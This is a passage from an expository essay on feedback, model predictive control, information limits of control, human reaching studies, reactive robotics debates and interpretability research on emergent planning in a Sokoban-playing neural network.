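| 2 | 0.80 | 17.05 | 1.10 | 17.25 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 16.65 | 1.15 | 17.13 |
| In the end | 0.80 | 13 | 1.20 | 17 |

The replay heater leaves the room at 13 °C, although every command was exactly the one on its list. The feedback heater keeps the room at 17 °C with a command of 1.2, which nothing in it foretold. (A 1.2 does appear in the original list, but only as a passing command while the room was warming up.)

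In a settled room the heating equals the heat lost, so the command is 0.1 × (temperature − outside temperature). A change in the weather therefore has to show up in the room's temperature, in the heater's command or in both:

change outside = change in room temperature − 10 × change in command

For a fall of 5 degrees outside, the changes are as follows.

| Heater | Change in resting temperature | Change in command |
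|---|---|---|
| Replay | −5 | 0 |
| Proportional feedback | −1 | +0.4 |
| Feedback with integral action | 0 | +0.5 |

Without a reliable weather forecast, a designer can guarantee the heater's final command or the room's final temperature, but not both. With integral action, the designer can guarantee that the room will settle at 20 °C in any steady weather the heater is powerful enough to handle, but can't say in advance how hard the heater will be working.

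In practice, the householder with the replay heater would notice the cold and rewrite the list. This would close the feedback loop, with the householder doing for the heater what PLANEX did for Shakey.

### Planning again at every step

Model predictive control goes further and replans at every step, even when nothing has gone wrong. The controller measures the state of the plant and uses a model to predict the results of many possible command sequences, each covering a limited number of future steps. It picks the sequence with the lowest predicted cost, carries out the first command, discards the rest and starts again from a new measurement.

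The essay *Feedback is central to agency* describes a self-driving car whose software simulates many plans for the next few seconds or minutes to see whether each would make the car hit another vehicle or reach its destination. The essay calls this a "two-level adaptive system", because the search closes in on a good plan much as the car closes in on its destination. A simpler car might work like a thermostat, just moving a little to the left whenever another vehicle came too close on the right.

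A planner can also control the heated room. The room's simple law minimises a cost function that weighs temperature errors against effort, so a planner that minimises the same function with an accurate model should choose the same commands. When the room is at 10 °C, the planner computes 4, 2.4, 1.6, 1.2, 1.0 and so on, sends the 4 and discards the rest. At 14 °C, it computes 2.4, 1.6, 1.2, 1.0 and so on, and sends the 2.4. Someone who sees only the heater's output can't tell whether it came from a search through thousands of sequences or from one subtraction and one multiplication.

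The match is exact only if the plan covers the whole future. If it covers only a few steps, the calculation leaves out some of the benefit of heating early, so the first command is lower.

| Steps the planner looks ahead | First command at 10 °C |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.73 |
| 3 | 3.93 |
| 4 | 3.98 |
| 5 | 4.00 |

A planner with a short horizon doesn't follow its own plans. Looking two steps ahead from 10 °C, it plans to send 3.73 and then 1.97. It sends the 3.73, and the room warms exactly as predicted. But at the next step, its two-step horizon includes a step that the first plan didn't cover, so it makes a new plan and sends 2.36 instead of the planned 1.97.

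A planner with a wrong model can make the same mistake indefinitely. Suppose it is 5 °C outside, but the planner's model still assumes 10 °C. The room settles at 17 °C, just as it does with the simple law. At every step the planner computes the sequence 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 and so on, which it expects to warm the room to 17.5 and then 17.75. It sends the 1.2, the room stays at 17, and the planner computes the same sequence again. It never sends the 1.0. (Engineers usually avoid this by having the controller compare its forecasts with what happens and estimate the missing heat loss.)

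The replanning heater therefore has a plan in the ordinary sense, completed before it acts, but the plan doesn't reliably predict what the heater will do. *Feedback is central to agency* describes a further difficulty for driving software. Other drivers react to what the car does, so the world the software simulates depends partly on the plan that the simulation is helping to choose.

### A thermostat that expects guests

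Planning makes a visible difference when a controller can detect signs of a disturbance in advance. In an online exchange, Kennaway doubted that a thermostat would control a room any better if it contained a model. Kennaway argued that a thermostat that turns the heating on is already warming the room as fast as it can, and that it then keeps the temperature close to the setting whatever happens. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied by imagining a thermostat with a supercomputer and a camera that takes one picture a minute. It would learn to predict the next temperature and picture from earlier ones, and it might learn that cocktail glasses mean a party is about to start. It could then simulate possible heater settings for the next hour and let the room cool a little before the guests warmed it.

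Kennaway asked what could be gained by controlling the room's temperature less well now. Byrnes answered with an example in which the house has no cooling and the penalty is the square of the error. An error of 0 degrees now and 10 degrees during the party gives a total penalty of 100, while an error of −2 now and 8 during the party gives 4 + 64 = 68.

This slightly favors the planner, because some of the early cooling wears off before the party ends. Suppose the heated room has a target of 20 °C, the temperature outside is 10 °C, and the guests add 2 degrees per step for four steps. The heater is off throughout the party, and the only choice is how early to turn it off.

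| Heater off before the party | Temperature when guests arrive | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 20 | 23.8 |
| 1 step | 19 | 13.9 |
| 2 steps | 18.1 | 11.8 |
| 3 steps | 17.3 | 17.4 |

Turning the heater off two steps early halves the cost. No rule that uses only the present temperature can do this, because the room is at 20 °C whether or not there is a party that evening. An observer can also tell the replanning heater from the simple one by checking whether it responds to the cocktail glasses, since only a heater that uses predictions can do so.

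Byrnes wasn't proposing that anyone build such a thermostat, and Kennaway compared it to the useless gadgets in a comic science-fiction series. They disagreed partly about which houses matter. In a house with good air conditioning, an ordinary feedback controller could remove the guests' heat as it arrived, so planning would gain very little. Kennaway also pointed out that a controller has trouble learning how a room behaves while holding the temperature steady. Byrnes answered that the controller should occasionally try something other than its best plan.

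### How much a reading is worth

Touchette and Lloyd proved a limit on how much feedback can add to commands that somebody has chosen without looking. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), measure uncertainty about the controlled system by its entropy, as Conant and Ashby did. They show that each bit of information a controller gathers about the system can lower the system's entropy by at most one bit more than open-loop control could. In symbols:

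ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C)

X is the state of the system before the controller acts, and C is the command. The two ΔH terms are the reductions in entropy with and without feedback, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between state and command. In open-loop control, the controller chooses the command without measuring the state, so I(X; C) is zero.

The longer paper *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* gives a short proof of the bound. A feedback controller that has just taken a reading is like an open-loop controller that faces a narrower range of possible states. For each command, the final entropy is therefore at least the entropy left after the reading minus the most that an open-loop action can remove. Averaging over the commands gives the bound, because a reading removes I(X; C) bits on average. ΔH(open) has to be the largest reduction from any starting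 range, because an action that removes little entropy from the full range might remove more from a narrow one.

Their simplest example is a system with two states, such as a switch that is equally likely to be up or down. The controller can either leave the switch alone or flip it. Without looking, it can't make the switch's position any more certain, because the switch is still equally likely to be up or down after a flip. If the controller looks first, it can always leave the switch up, so one bit of information removes one bit of uncertainty. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, a reading provides only 0.53 bits of information, and the switch's entropy falls by the same amount. A controller that could push the switch up, whatever its position, wouldn't need to look.

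Suppose a room's temperature is equally likely to be anywhere between 16 and 24 °C. A sensor reports which one-degree band it is in, and a machine heats or cools the room by the difference between the middle of that band and 20 °C. The room ends up between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, an eighth of the original range. The sensor reports one of eight equally likely bands, which is three bits of information, and the entropy of the temperature falls by the same amount.

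Controllers often waste some of the information they gather. Suppose a room's temperature varies around 20 °C with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the sensor's errors have the same standard deviation. If the controller corrects the full measured deviation from 20 °C, it replaces the room's variation with the sensor's, and the standard deviation is still 2 degrees. Touchette and Lloyd show that it should correct only part of the measured deviation, in this case half. This uses all the information in the reading and reduces the standard deviation to 1.4 degrees.

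The bound also explains why commands that reduce uncertainty in this way can't all be known in advance. The mutual information between state and command can't exceed the entropy of the command. In the room with eight bands, the machine's correction has eight equally likely values, so its entropy before the reading is three bits, which is also how much uncertainty the machine removes from the room. If somebody could name the correction before the reading, the correction wouldn't depend on the reading, and the machine would do no better than a replay heater.

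With the replay heater, the room still recovers from disturbances because it leaks heat. If a draught cools the room by one degree and then stops, a tenth of the difference fades at each step without any response from the heater. This lowers the entropy of the temperature by 0.15 bits a step. The feedback law halves any difference, which lowers the entropy by one bit, so its sensor has to supply at least the remaining 0.85 bits at that step.

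In a chaotic system, small errors grow, so an open-loop controller's list of commands soon fails. In Touchette and Lloyd's example, a number x between 0 and 1 changes at each step to 3.7825 × x × (1 − x). If x is at 0.7356 it stays there, but a small error grows about a hundredfold in eight steps. In their simulation, a feedback controller changed the multiplier slightly whenever x came close to 0.7356. It held x there from step 50 to step 150, and x began to vary chaotically again as soon as they switched the controller off.

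Like Conant and Ashby's theorem, the bound concerns uncertainty and does not depend on the desired temperature. It is also less useful for longer tasks. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the multi-step version very weak, because it guarantees only that some strategy obeys the limit and leaves out how a command depends on earlier readings. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) still builds on the idea, treating control as a reduction in uncertainty and applying this to reducing the drag of turbulent flow along a wall.

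### Reaching for a target that moves

A brain could in principle move an arm the way the replay heater warms a room, by preparing a list of muscle commands and then sending them. To test whether it does, experimenters move the target after the hand has started towards it.

Liu and Todorov, in *Evidence for the Flexible Sensorimotor Strategies Predicted by Optimal Feedback Control* (2007), had seven people reach 30 cm across a table in 600 to 800 milliseconds with their hands hidden from view. In 180 of each person's 240 reaches, the target jumped 5 cm to one side of the hand's path, 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds after the movement began. People changed course mid-reach. When the jump came early, the correction was so smooth that it was barely visible in the hand's speed.

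Such corrections are fast. In *No effect of triple-pulse TMS medial to intraparietal sulcus on online correction*, they began about 240 milliseconds after the target jumped, in reaches that lasted 439 milliseconds on average. They can also happen against a person's intentions. Pisella, Gréa and colleagues (2000), in *An 'automatic pilot' for the hand in human posterior parietal cortex*, told one group to redirect the hand if the target jumped and another to stop moving. People told to stop often redirected a fast-moving hand anyway.

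These results rule out a list that runs to the end regardless, but the brain could still compute a new list after each jump, as the replanning heater does after each reading. The case for planned paths has rested largely on how regular reaches are. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a recent review, notes that different people reach for a cup of coffee in strikingly similar ways, though there are infinitely many ways to do it. A well-known model explains the typical path as the one with the least jerk, meaning the smoothest changes in acceleration. Many researchers took the model's success as evidence that the brain plans the path in advance.

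Liu and Todorov reject that inference, because a feedback law with no planned path produces exactly the same movement. At each instant, the law computes the jerk from the hand's present state and the time remaining, r:

jerk = 60 × (distance left)/r³ − 36 × velocity/r² − 9 × acceleration/r

If nothing disturbs the reach, the hand follows the smoothest path, although the control law doesn't store or compute that path. The heated room has the same ambiguity, because its control law and its planner produce the same commands.

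When the target jumped at 300 milliseconds, people corrected incompletely and stopped short of its new position. They had enough time to reach it, since the corrections lasted about 400 milliseconds and an accurate 5 cm movement takes less than 300. Neither version of the smooth-path model predicts this, because in both the hand always reaches the target.

Optimal feedback control, the theory that Todorov developed with Michael Jordan, does predict incomplete late corrections. On this theory, the brain uses a control law that makes the best compromise between accuracy, effort and coming to a stop, given that nerves and muscles are noisy. The law includes no desired path for the hand. Near the end of a reach, the best law gives priority to stopping, so it responds weakly to a late change in the target's position. If that is right, people should be more accurate when they don't have to stop.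 Liu and Todorov tested this by having people reach for a target mounted on a robot, which sometimes moved it 9 cm. Late corrections were more complete when people were allowed to hit the target hard instead of touching it gently. This result is better evidence than the model's close fit to the first experiment, because Liu and Todorov had adjusted some of the model's numbers to match those data.

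Todorov and Jordan further conclude, in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, that the best law corrects only the deviations that interfere with the task. Suppose a task requires two quantities to add up to 20. If one drifts to 12 and the other to 8, the total is still right and the law does nothing. A controller following a plan of 10 and 10 would correct both, wasting effort and adding noise. The principle explains why people can achieve the same result repeatedly with movements that are never quite the same.

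*Optimal Task-Dependent Changes of Bimanual Feedback Control and Adaptation* reports an experiment of this kind with ten people. In one condition, each hand moved its own cursor to its own target. In the other, a single cursor showed the average position of the two hands. On half the trials, a force pushed one hand off course. With a single cursor, only the average matters, so the theory predicts that the other hand will help correct the error. People's corrections changed with the task as the theory predicted, although the reaches were physically similar.

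### Movements that the brain prepares

Some movements are over before the senses can correct them. A saccade, the quick jump of the eyes from one point to another, usually takes less than a tenth of a second. Liu and Todorov allow 120 milliseconds for a change in a target's position to begin to affect the arm, so a correction with a similar delay would come too late for most saccades. Rosenblueth and colleagues' frog likewise strikes at a fly without guidance on the way. The replay heater is a fairly good comparison for such movements, though the brain may still adjust a saccade by keeping track of the commands it has already sent.

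Slower movements also involve preparation. When a monkey has seen a target but must wait for a signal before reaching, neurons in the motor areas of its brain are already active in a pattern that depends on where the hand will go. *Simultaneous motor preparation and execution in a last-moment reach correction task* describes an experiment in which two monkeys waited in this way. On 20% of trials the target moved after the signal but before the hand did. As the title indicates, the brain can prepare a correction while carrying out the reach, so not all preparation happens before the movement begins.

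People can prepare more than one movement ahead. In *Future movement plans interact in sequential arm movements* (2024), participants reached for a series of targets and could see up to three of them ahead. As the hand arrived at one target, the experimenters sometimes moved the target that was two reaches away. This interfered with the sequence, so people must already have been taking that target into account. This is good evidence that people make a plan before carrying it out. But the plan could be a list of places to reach, with the muscle commands for each reach produced through feedback, just as a driver can know the next three turns without knowing how the steering wheel will move.

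The preparation that researchers see in the brain could be preparation of a control law. *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning* notes that in feedback models the brain can set the strength of its corrections before a movement starts, but the commands are determined only during the movement. The paper gives lists of commands a larger role than those models do. Before they move, people can prepare to tense opposing muscles together, which stiffens a joint. A stiff arm resists a push without waiting for a signal from the senses, so a fixed list of muscle commands can cope with some disturbances, much as the replay heater recovers from a brief draught.

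## If the controller computes no plan, where was the planning done?

A heater that replans at every step makes the same choice whenever it meets the same conditions. Its maker could therefore do all the planning in the factory, store the best first command for every temperature, and sell a heater that only looks them up. This heater would behave exactly like the one that replans, though it would compute no plan itself.

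### A planner turned into a table

Engineers build such controllers and call the method explicit model predictive control. The ordinary method is slow because, after every reading, the controller must find the best command sequence within limits such as a heater's maximum output. In *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems*, Bemporad, Morari and colleagues (2002) solved this problem in advance for every state of plants with linear equations and a quadratic objective. They showed that the solution divides the possible states into regions, each with its own linear rule, and that the command never jumps at a border. The finished controller only has to find the right region and apply its rule. According to *The explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming*, an earlier version of the work, this controller keeps all the stability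 and performance of the planner it replaces. *Explicit approaches to constrained model predictive control* (2004) adds that it can take readings more often and needs only simple software.

The table for the heated room is very small. Suppose it is 10 °C outside, the heater can add between 0 and 2 degrees a step, and the planner minimises the same cost as before, with squared temperature errors counting 0.44 times as much as squared deviations in heating. When the room is below 15 °C, the best first command is 2, and when it is above 20 °C, the best is 0. Between those temperatures it is 0.4(20 − T), which is the proportional thermostat's formula. Someone inspecting the heater couldn't tell whether the 0.4 came from a planner or a lucky guess.

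The table can also include rules that prepare for future events. Suppose the boiler sometimes spends a step heating the hot-water tank instead of the room, and signals this to the heater one step ahead. A planner would warm the room slightly more beforehand. Solving the planner's problem for every temperature gives a second set of rules, which the heater uses when it receives the signal.

| Command | Normal step | Step before the tank |
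|---|---|---|
| 2 (full heat) | Below 15.0 °C | Below 16.0 °C |
| Linear rule | 0.40(20.0 − T) | 0.47(20.3 − T) |
| 0 (off) | Above 20.0 °C | Above 20.3 °C |

At 18 °C the heater normally sends 0.80, but with notice that the boiler will be busy it sends about 1.08. The room rises to 18.3 °C and then, while the boiler is busy, falls to 17.4 °C instead of 17.2 °C. The heater never calculates how cold the room will get, though to an observer it would seem to be preparing for the interruption. An engineer's computer did that calculation months earlier, and the heater follows the slightly different rule that resulted.

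The method's weakness is the size of its table. Each command in a plan can be at its maximum, at its minimum or somewhere between, so a ten-step plan has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations. Hardly any of these need a region in the heated room's table, but a plant with many variables can need more regions than a small controller can store.

### Robots that did without a planner

AI researchers had argued about this kind of move in the 1980s, when several were trying to build robots that acted without stopping to plan. *Hierarchical Control*, from an AI textbook, gives the usual complaints about sense-plan-act. Slow reasoning about distant goals is hard to combine with the quick reactions a robot needs to avoid obstacles, and any description of the world may depend on what the robot will use it for.

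Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, proposed in 1986 to build robots in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors by itself. The bottom layer of a robot called Allen kept it away from obstacles. The second made it wander, choosing a random direction about every ten seconds, and the third made it look for distant places and head towards them. Higher layers could override lower ones, but no part of the robot held a map or a list of future actions. Brooks tested each layer on the real robot before adding another, so he worked out the priorities in the laboratory, partly by trial and error, instead of leaving them to a planner.

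A layered controller can include a plan. The textbook's example is a delivery robot whose top layer holds a list of places to visit and passes them down one at a time. The middle layer steers the robot toward the current place and turns it left whenever its whisker touches something. The robot has no map of the obstacles, and its path around them isn't in the list.

Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, at the institute that had built Shakey, came closest to explicit model predictive control. They wanted the designer to write goals and facts in a symbolic language, and a compiler to turn them into a circuit. For example, a designer might write that the house should be warm, that the furnace warms it, and that heating is wasted while a window is open. The compiler could reduce these statements to a single gate that turns on the furnace when one sensor detects cold and another detects a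 closed window. The gate contains no symbol for a warm house or statement that furnaces produce heat.

They still held that such a circuit could know things. On their definition, a machine in a certain state knows a fact if the fact is true whenever the machine is in that state. If the gate is on only when the room is cold, it knows the room is cold when it is on. This resembles the beliefs that Virgo and colleagues attribute to a thermostat, except that Rosenschein and Kaelbling's designer starts with what the circuit should know and derives the circuit from that. The designer can prove that the circuit has this knowledge, but only from a description of the surroundings, so the proof doesn't apply if the description is wrong, for example because there is an ice pack on the sensor.

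Philip Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, wrote a program called Pengi that played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at killer bees. They did not want to compile a plan. In *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989), Chapman writes that the program's operation "involves no plans", but he also denies that it is merely reactive, because it keeps track of what it is looking at. He thinks planners suit puzzles that can be solved once and for all, whereas Pengi has to keep responding to new situations.

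Agre and Chapman thought that people use plans as a form of communication. Someone following directions to a station has to work out which street "the second left" refers to, but doesn't need to be told to walk round a parked van. Because the user has common sense, Chapman argues, a plan can be far simpler than the activity it describes, and need only cover the points where the right course isn't clear. By contrast, a heater's table needs an entry for every temperature, because the heater has no common sense with which to fill a gap.

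The anthropologist Lucy Suchman reached a similar view from watching people use a photocopier. Its help system was designed as if users were following a plan for the job, and it matched their actions to that plan. But the machine could detect little beyond which buttons they pressed and which covers they opened, so when they misunderstood a step, it often went on to give instructions for a different situation. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman compares a plan to a canoeist's decision, above some rapids, to keep left and pass between two rocks. The decision puts the canoeist in a good position to handle the current with skill, but it doesn't determine the strokes. Suchman argues that people use plans as resources when they act, but that their actions never simply follow from those plans.

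If Suchman is right, a control law isn't much like a human plan, because it determines every command. The planning that went into the table might still have been like a human plan, since the engineer who computed the table probably began with a rough plan for the project and changed it several times.

### How large would the table be?

In 1987, Marcel Schoppers proposed an extreme form of planning in advance, which he called "universal plans". *On the Size of Reactive Plans* defines a universal plan as one that assigns an action to every state, so that the device using it selects its next action after each step without generating a sequence. One of Schoppers's examples was a robot that stacks blocks while a baby wanders about knocking them over. The plan still applies after the baby interferes, because it already covers every state that could result.

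AI Magazine's *Vol. 10 No. 4* (1989) carried a debate about the idea. Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, argued that the plans would be too big, and supported this by counting. A device with n on-off sensors can face 2ⁿ situations. If it has only to decide in each whether to act, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible universal plans. Now suppose that the device is a circuit of g gates with two inputs each. There are 16 kinds of gate, and each input can come from any sensor or gate, so there are at most

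16ᵍ × (g + n)²ᵍ⁺¹

different circuits. Unless g is large, there are far fewer circuits than plans, and most plans have no circuit. Solving for g gives roughly these sizes:

| Sensors | Situations | Gates that almost every plan needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | At least 60 |
| 20 | 1 million | At least 31,000 |
| 30 | 1 billion | At least 20 million |

Each extra sensor nearly doubles the size of the circuit. Allowing approximately correct actions doesn't help much, because the table already assumes the simplest possible choice, whether or not to act.

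In one of Ginsberg's examples, nine blocks that have to spell "fruitcake" can be in more than 9!, or 362,880, situations. In another, a chess player who plans to trap the opponent's queen can ignore the possibility that the opponent will leave it there to be captured, since the game would then be easy to win, but a universal plan must include a reply to that too. In a third, a person who kept losing blocks to the baby might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the sensible choice depends on many details, including whose baby it is.

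Ginsberg concluded that a robot has to look and think before it acts. But a planning program also runs on gates, so the counting argument seems to show that planning is impossible too. Ginsberg saw this and replied that people evidently can work out what to do in a predictable world, so a program that imitates them might be able to as well.

Chapman pointed out that this reply considerably weakens the case against tables, because if predictable surroundings can make planning practical, they can make tables practical too. The count covers all possible plans, and nearly all of them are useless random lists of actions. The same counting argument would imply that vision requires a circuit that grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The heated room shows how much structure can simplify a controller. An eight-bit thermometer has 256 possible readings and there are 2²⁵⁶ ways of assigning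 "on" or "off" to them, but a useful thermostat needs only one threshold. Schoppers's own defence, which described reaction plans as caches, or stores of answers worked out earlier, also relied largely on the structure of real problems.

Chapman then wrote a program called Blockhead, in a day, to solve the fruitcake problem. Blockhead copies a visible stack of labelled blocks. Its visual system can move a few markers about the scene, and a circuit of 152 gates determines where they go. Blockhead puts one marker on the bottom block of the model stack and another on some block with the same letter. If anything is on top of that second block, Blockhead moves it to the table, one block at a time. It then adds the second block to the copy and moves the first marker up one place. It never represents the whole scene, because it makes no difference which blocks are in the way. Chapman's demonstration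 used 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them.

The 152 gates don't include the visual system, which can find a block with a given letter on request. Chapman let this system read the blocks' positions directly instead of working from an image. Ginsberg had already complained that an earlier solution to the fruitcake problem relied on sensors designed for it, and that Rosenschein and Kaelbling allowed unlimited processing between the sensors and the circuit, which could include a planner. Chapman's markers are less suspicious, since they would be useful for many other tasks. But the problem is easy because a misplaced block can always go back on the table, so Blockhead never needs to check whether a move will cause trouble later.

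Neither Ginsberg nor Chapman disproved the other's main practical claim. Ginsberg accepted that a designer could plan in advance for every likely contingency, and objected only to planning for all possible ones. Chapman accepted that many tasks need plans, and thought nobody yet knew how people used them.

### Whose reasoning does the device run on?

When a heater follows a table that a planner computed, it isn't obvious whether to credit the heater with the planning. Kennaway and a critic disagreed about this in the LessWrong discussion of control systems. Kennaway argued that once a controller is finished, its operation is "screened off", a term from statistics, from the designer's reasoning. If you know exactly what is in the device, learning how the designer thought of it tells you nothing more about what the device will do. Kennaway added that designers are sometimes wrong about how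 their own inventions work, so the mechanism is the better guide.

The critic replied that one might as well say a rational person succeeds through actions and not through choosing them. People in a familiar situation often repeat what worked last time without thinking it through again. We still call them rational, though they are using a cached result. On this view, a thermostat also runs on cached reasoning, even though it couldn't have produced its rule and can't judge whether the rule is any good.

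Kennaway seems right about how the device works. Suppose a factory meant to make a heater with a gain of 0.7, but a misprint in the instructions produced one with a gain of 0.4. It would heat every room exactly as a heater carefully optimised to have a gain of 0.4 does, so the optimisation can't be part of what happens in the room.

The comparison with a person also fails because someone who repeats an old decision can usually reconsider it if the result is surprising. When the builder insulated the heated room, an engineer who still had the planner could have raised the gain to 0.48, but the heater kept its gain of 0.4. It stored the gain without the calculation that produced it, and nothing in it could detect that the gain was out of date.

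But Kennaway's answer doesn't explain why so many thermostats work. The critic attributed their success to whatever process had fitted them to their surroundings. The process that produced the table included planning in the full sense, with predicted temperatures and rejected alternatives, whereas an engineer may have fitted an ordinary thermostat by turning a screw until the room felt right.

Evolved controllers make the difference clearer. Kennaway pointed out that natural selection favours whatever reproduces, while the animal only carries out the resulting adaptations. Saying that body temperature helps an animal reproduce does not explain how the body controls it. The critic called evolution a very crude way of learning from evidence, but agreed that it has no model for predicting the results of a change. The change is tested by whether the animals that have it live or die.

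The tumbling rule of the bacterium *E. coli* takes it towards food about as well as a planned rule would. If planning means comparing predicted futures, however, nobody planned it. The critic can still say that the bacterium relies on cached evidence of what worked, but such evidence isn't a plan. So a good control law doesn't show that planning took place anywhere, even in the past.

### A network that nobody gave a plan

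Training a neural network resembles evolution in this respect. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections, called weights, so that rewarded actions become more likely. In "model-free" reinforcement learning, nobody gives the network a model of its surroundings or a procedure for searching through possible futures. One would expect training to produce something like a universal plan, compressed into the weights.

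Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained such a network on the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled area. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can leave a box stuck in a corner and make the puzzle unsolvable. This removes the advantage Blockhead had. Their network has three layers, which process the board three times before each move, and a memory that carries over from one move to the next.

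After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of levels it had never seen. It can't have stored an answer for every level, since even without walls there are about 400 billion ways to place four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight board. It had trained with four boxes but lost only 3.5% of its performance with seven.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects. A system that plans should cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data, and do better when it has longer to think. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. The explicit controller is such an imitation, and it fails the test of thinking time because a table gives the same answer however long one waits. The Sokoban network passed that test, solving about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when the researchers made it stand still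 for up to ten steps at the start.

### Reading the next moves

Doing better with more time suggests planning, but doesn't show what the network computes. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the network's internals in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They required a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

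The researchers trained linear probes on the network's internal state to predict, for each square of the board, in which direction the player would next push a box off it, if ever, and from which direction the player would next step onto it. A linear probe multiplies each internal number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The network keeps 32 numbers for each square in each layer, and the probe has one set of weights for each of the five possible outcomes (up, down, left, right and never), so it is too simple to solve the puzzle itself. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets before the player had moved.

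Predicting later actions from an internal state isn't enough to show that the state contains a plan. In the undisturbed heated room, a probe that had only the thermometer reading, T, could predict the command k steps ahead perfectly:

command = 0.8 + 0.4(18 − T)/2ᵏ

At 10 °C this gives commands of 4, 2.4, 1.6 and 1.2, although the thermostat computes only the 4. Because the room is simple, a probe could predict the later commands from the temperature reading. To address this problem, Bush and colleagues trained other probes on the picture of the board alone. Those probes did much worse, so the network must have computed most of what the successful probes read.

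The researchers also changed the plan. They designed levels where the player could take a short or a long route and normally took the short one. They then added numbers to the network's internal state that the probes would read as "never" along the short route and as the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the third layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of cases. In similar levels, a box went the long way in 80.6% of cases. Random changes of the same size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

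These levels were easy, and a harder test gave weaker results. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network and tried to redirect it in the middle of difficult levels. Changing the planned direction of a box worked in 49.3% of attempts on average. Because the network often doesn't push a box where it would get stuck, they also used a more generous count, in which a case was a success if at least one of the three other directions worked. By that count, the success rate was 82.5% for boxes but only 20.7% for changes to the player's planned path. The plan therefore seems to be mainly about boxes, with the player walking to wherever the next push requires. The probes could read over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

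### What the network does with extra time

A thermostat's reading changes only when the room's temperature does, but the Sokoban network's internal state keeps changing even while the board stays the same. When Bush and colleagues made the player wait for five steps, the network processed the same board 15 more times, and the routes that the probes decoded became steadily more like the ones the player eventually took. In some levels, the network at first planned an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

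Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that having the network wait for six steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. Without the wait, the network typically failed the additional levels because it pushed its first box onto a target too early and blocked the rest.

The network also sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step carried a small penalty. The researchers suspected that this gave it extra time to plan, and their tests supported the idea. On a 100-point scale, the plan improved by 0.96 points per step during these circles, against 0.60 at comparable moments elsewhere. Forcing the network to wait for six steps beforehand removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the player then made the same moves as it had after the circle for at least 30 steps in at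 least 60% of the levels. *Pacing Outside the Box* reports that a network given time to think often finds the solution during the wait and then carries it out straight away.

This is good evidence that the plan forms at run time, because a device that looked up a stored answer would gain nothing from walking in circles.

### How the routes grow

The 2024 study did not find the network comparing several complete plans and choosing the best, and concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't do so. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gave a more detailed account. It found that most of the network's internal numbers could be read without probes. These numbers are arranged in channels, each laid out like the board, and a high number at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. Erasing the memory in the 59 channels that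 hold routes cut the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.

The routes grow a few squares at a time. The network first marks squares beside the boxes and the targets. Fixed patterns of weights then extend the routes forwards from each box and backwards from each target until the two ends meet. If a route runs into a wall, negative numbers from the wall spread back along the route and erase it, so that another can replace it. If a box has two possible routes, each weakens the other until only the stronger is left. When the researchers cut the connections through which the two routes compete, both stayed active.

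The patterns that extend routes amount to part of a model, because they encode which square a push to the right leads to. Nobody designed them into the network, and the researchers found similar ones in four other separately trained networks. Strengthening the patterns by a factor of 1.4 enabled a network trained on ten-by-ten boards to solve a forty-by-forty level.

The preference for short routes is harder to find. The training reward subtracted a little for every step, but a route's length isn't stored in the numbers along it. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. In this one respect the network resembles the two-device room, which settles at a temperature that isn't stored anywhere.

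Both sides of the argument about cached reasoning have a point. Training fixed the method of extending and erasing routes, and the network can't revise it during a game. But the weights don't contain the route for a particular box in a particular level. The network computes that route after seeing the board, sometimes changes it, and then acts on it. That makes the network more like the heater that replans than like the table, even though it came from the same kind of trial and error that might produce a simple reflex. It also suggests that Ginsberg and Chapman were both partly right, because the network plans before it acts and does so with a fixed circuit of modest size.

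### Later work

Most of the evidence comes from one network design and one game, though Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man and in a network without memory. *Looped Actor* (2026) builds on these findings with a policy that applies the same block of computation repeatedly before each action. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports on related Sokoban networks trained for 50 million steps. Among networks with memory and the same small amount of computation, those with four layers solved 92.7% of test levels, while those with eight narrower layers solved 86.1%, so adding layers while making them narrower doesn't always help.

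Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether the network formed plans, without showing them the earlier results. On average the agents recovered 8.33 of 11 findings. They did well at reading plans with probes, less well at changing them, and missed that routes grow from both ends. The check isn't fully independent, because Chung worked on the original study and the agents' language models may have been trained on that study. Simple recall probably doesn't explain the result, though, since other research systems using some of the same models recovered less than a fifth of the findings.

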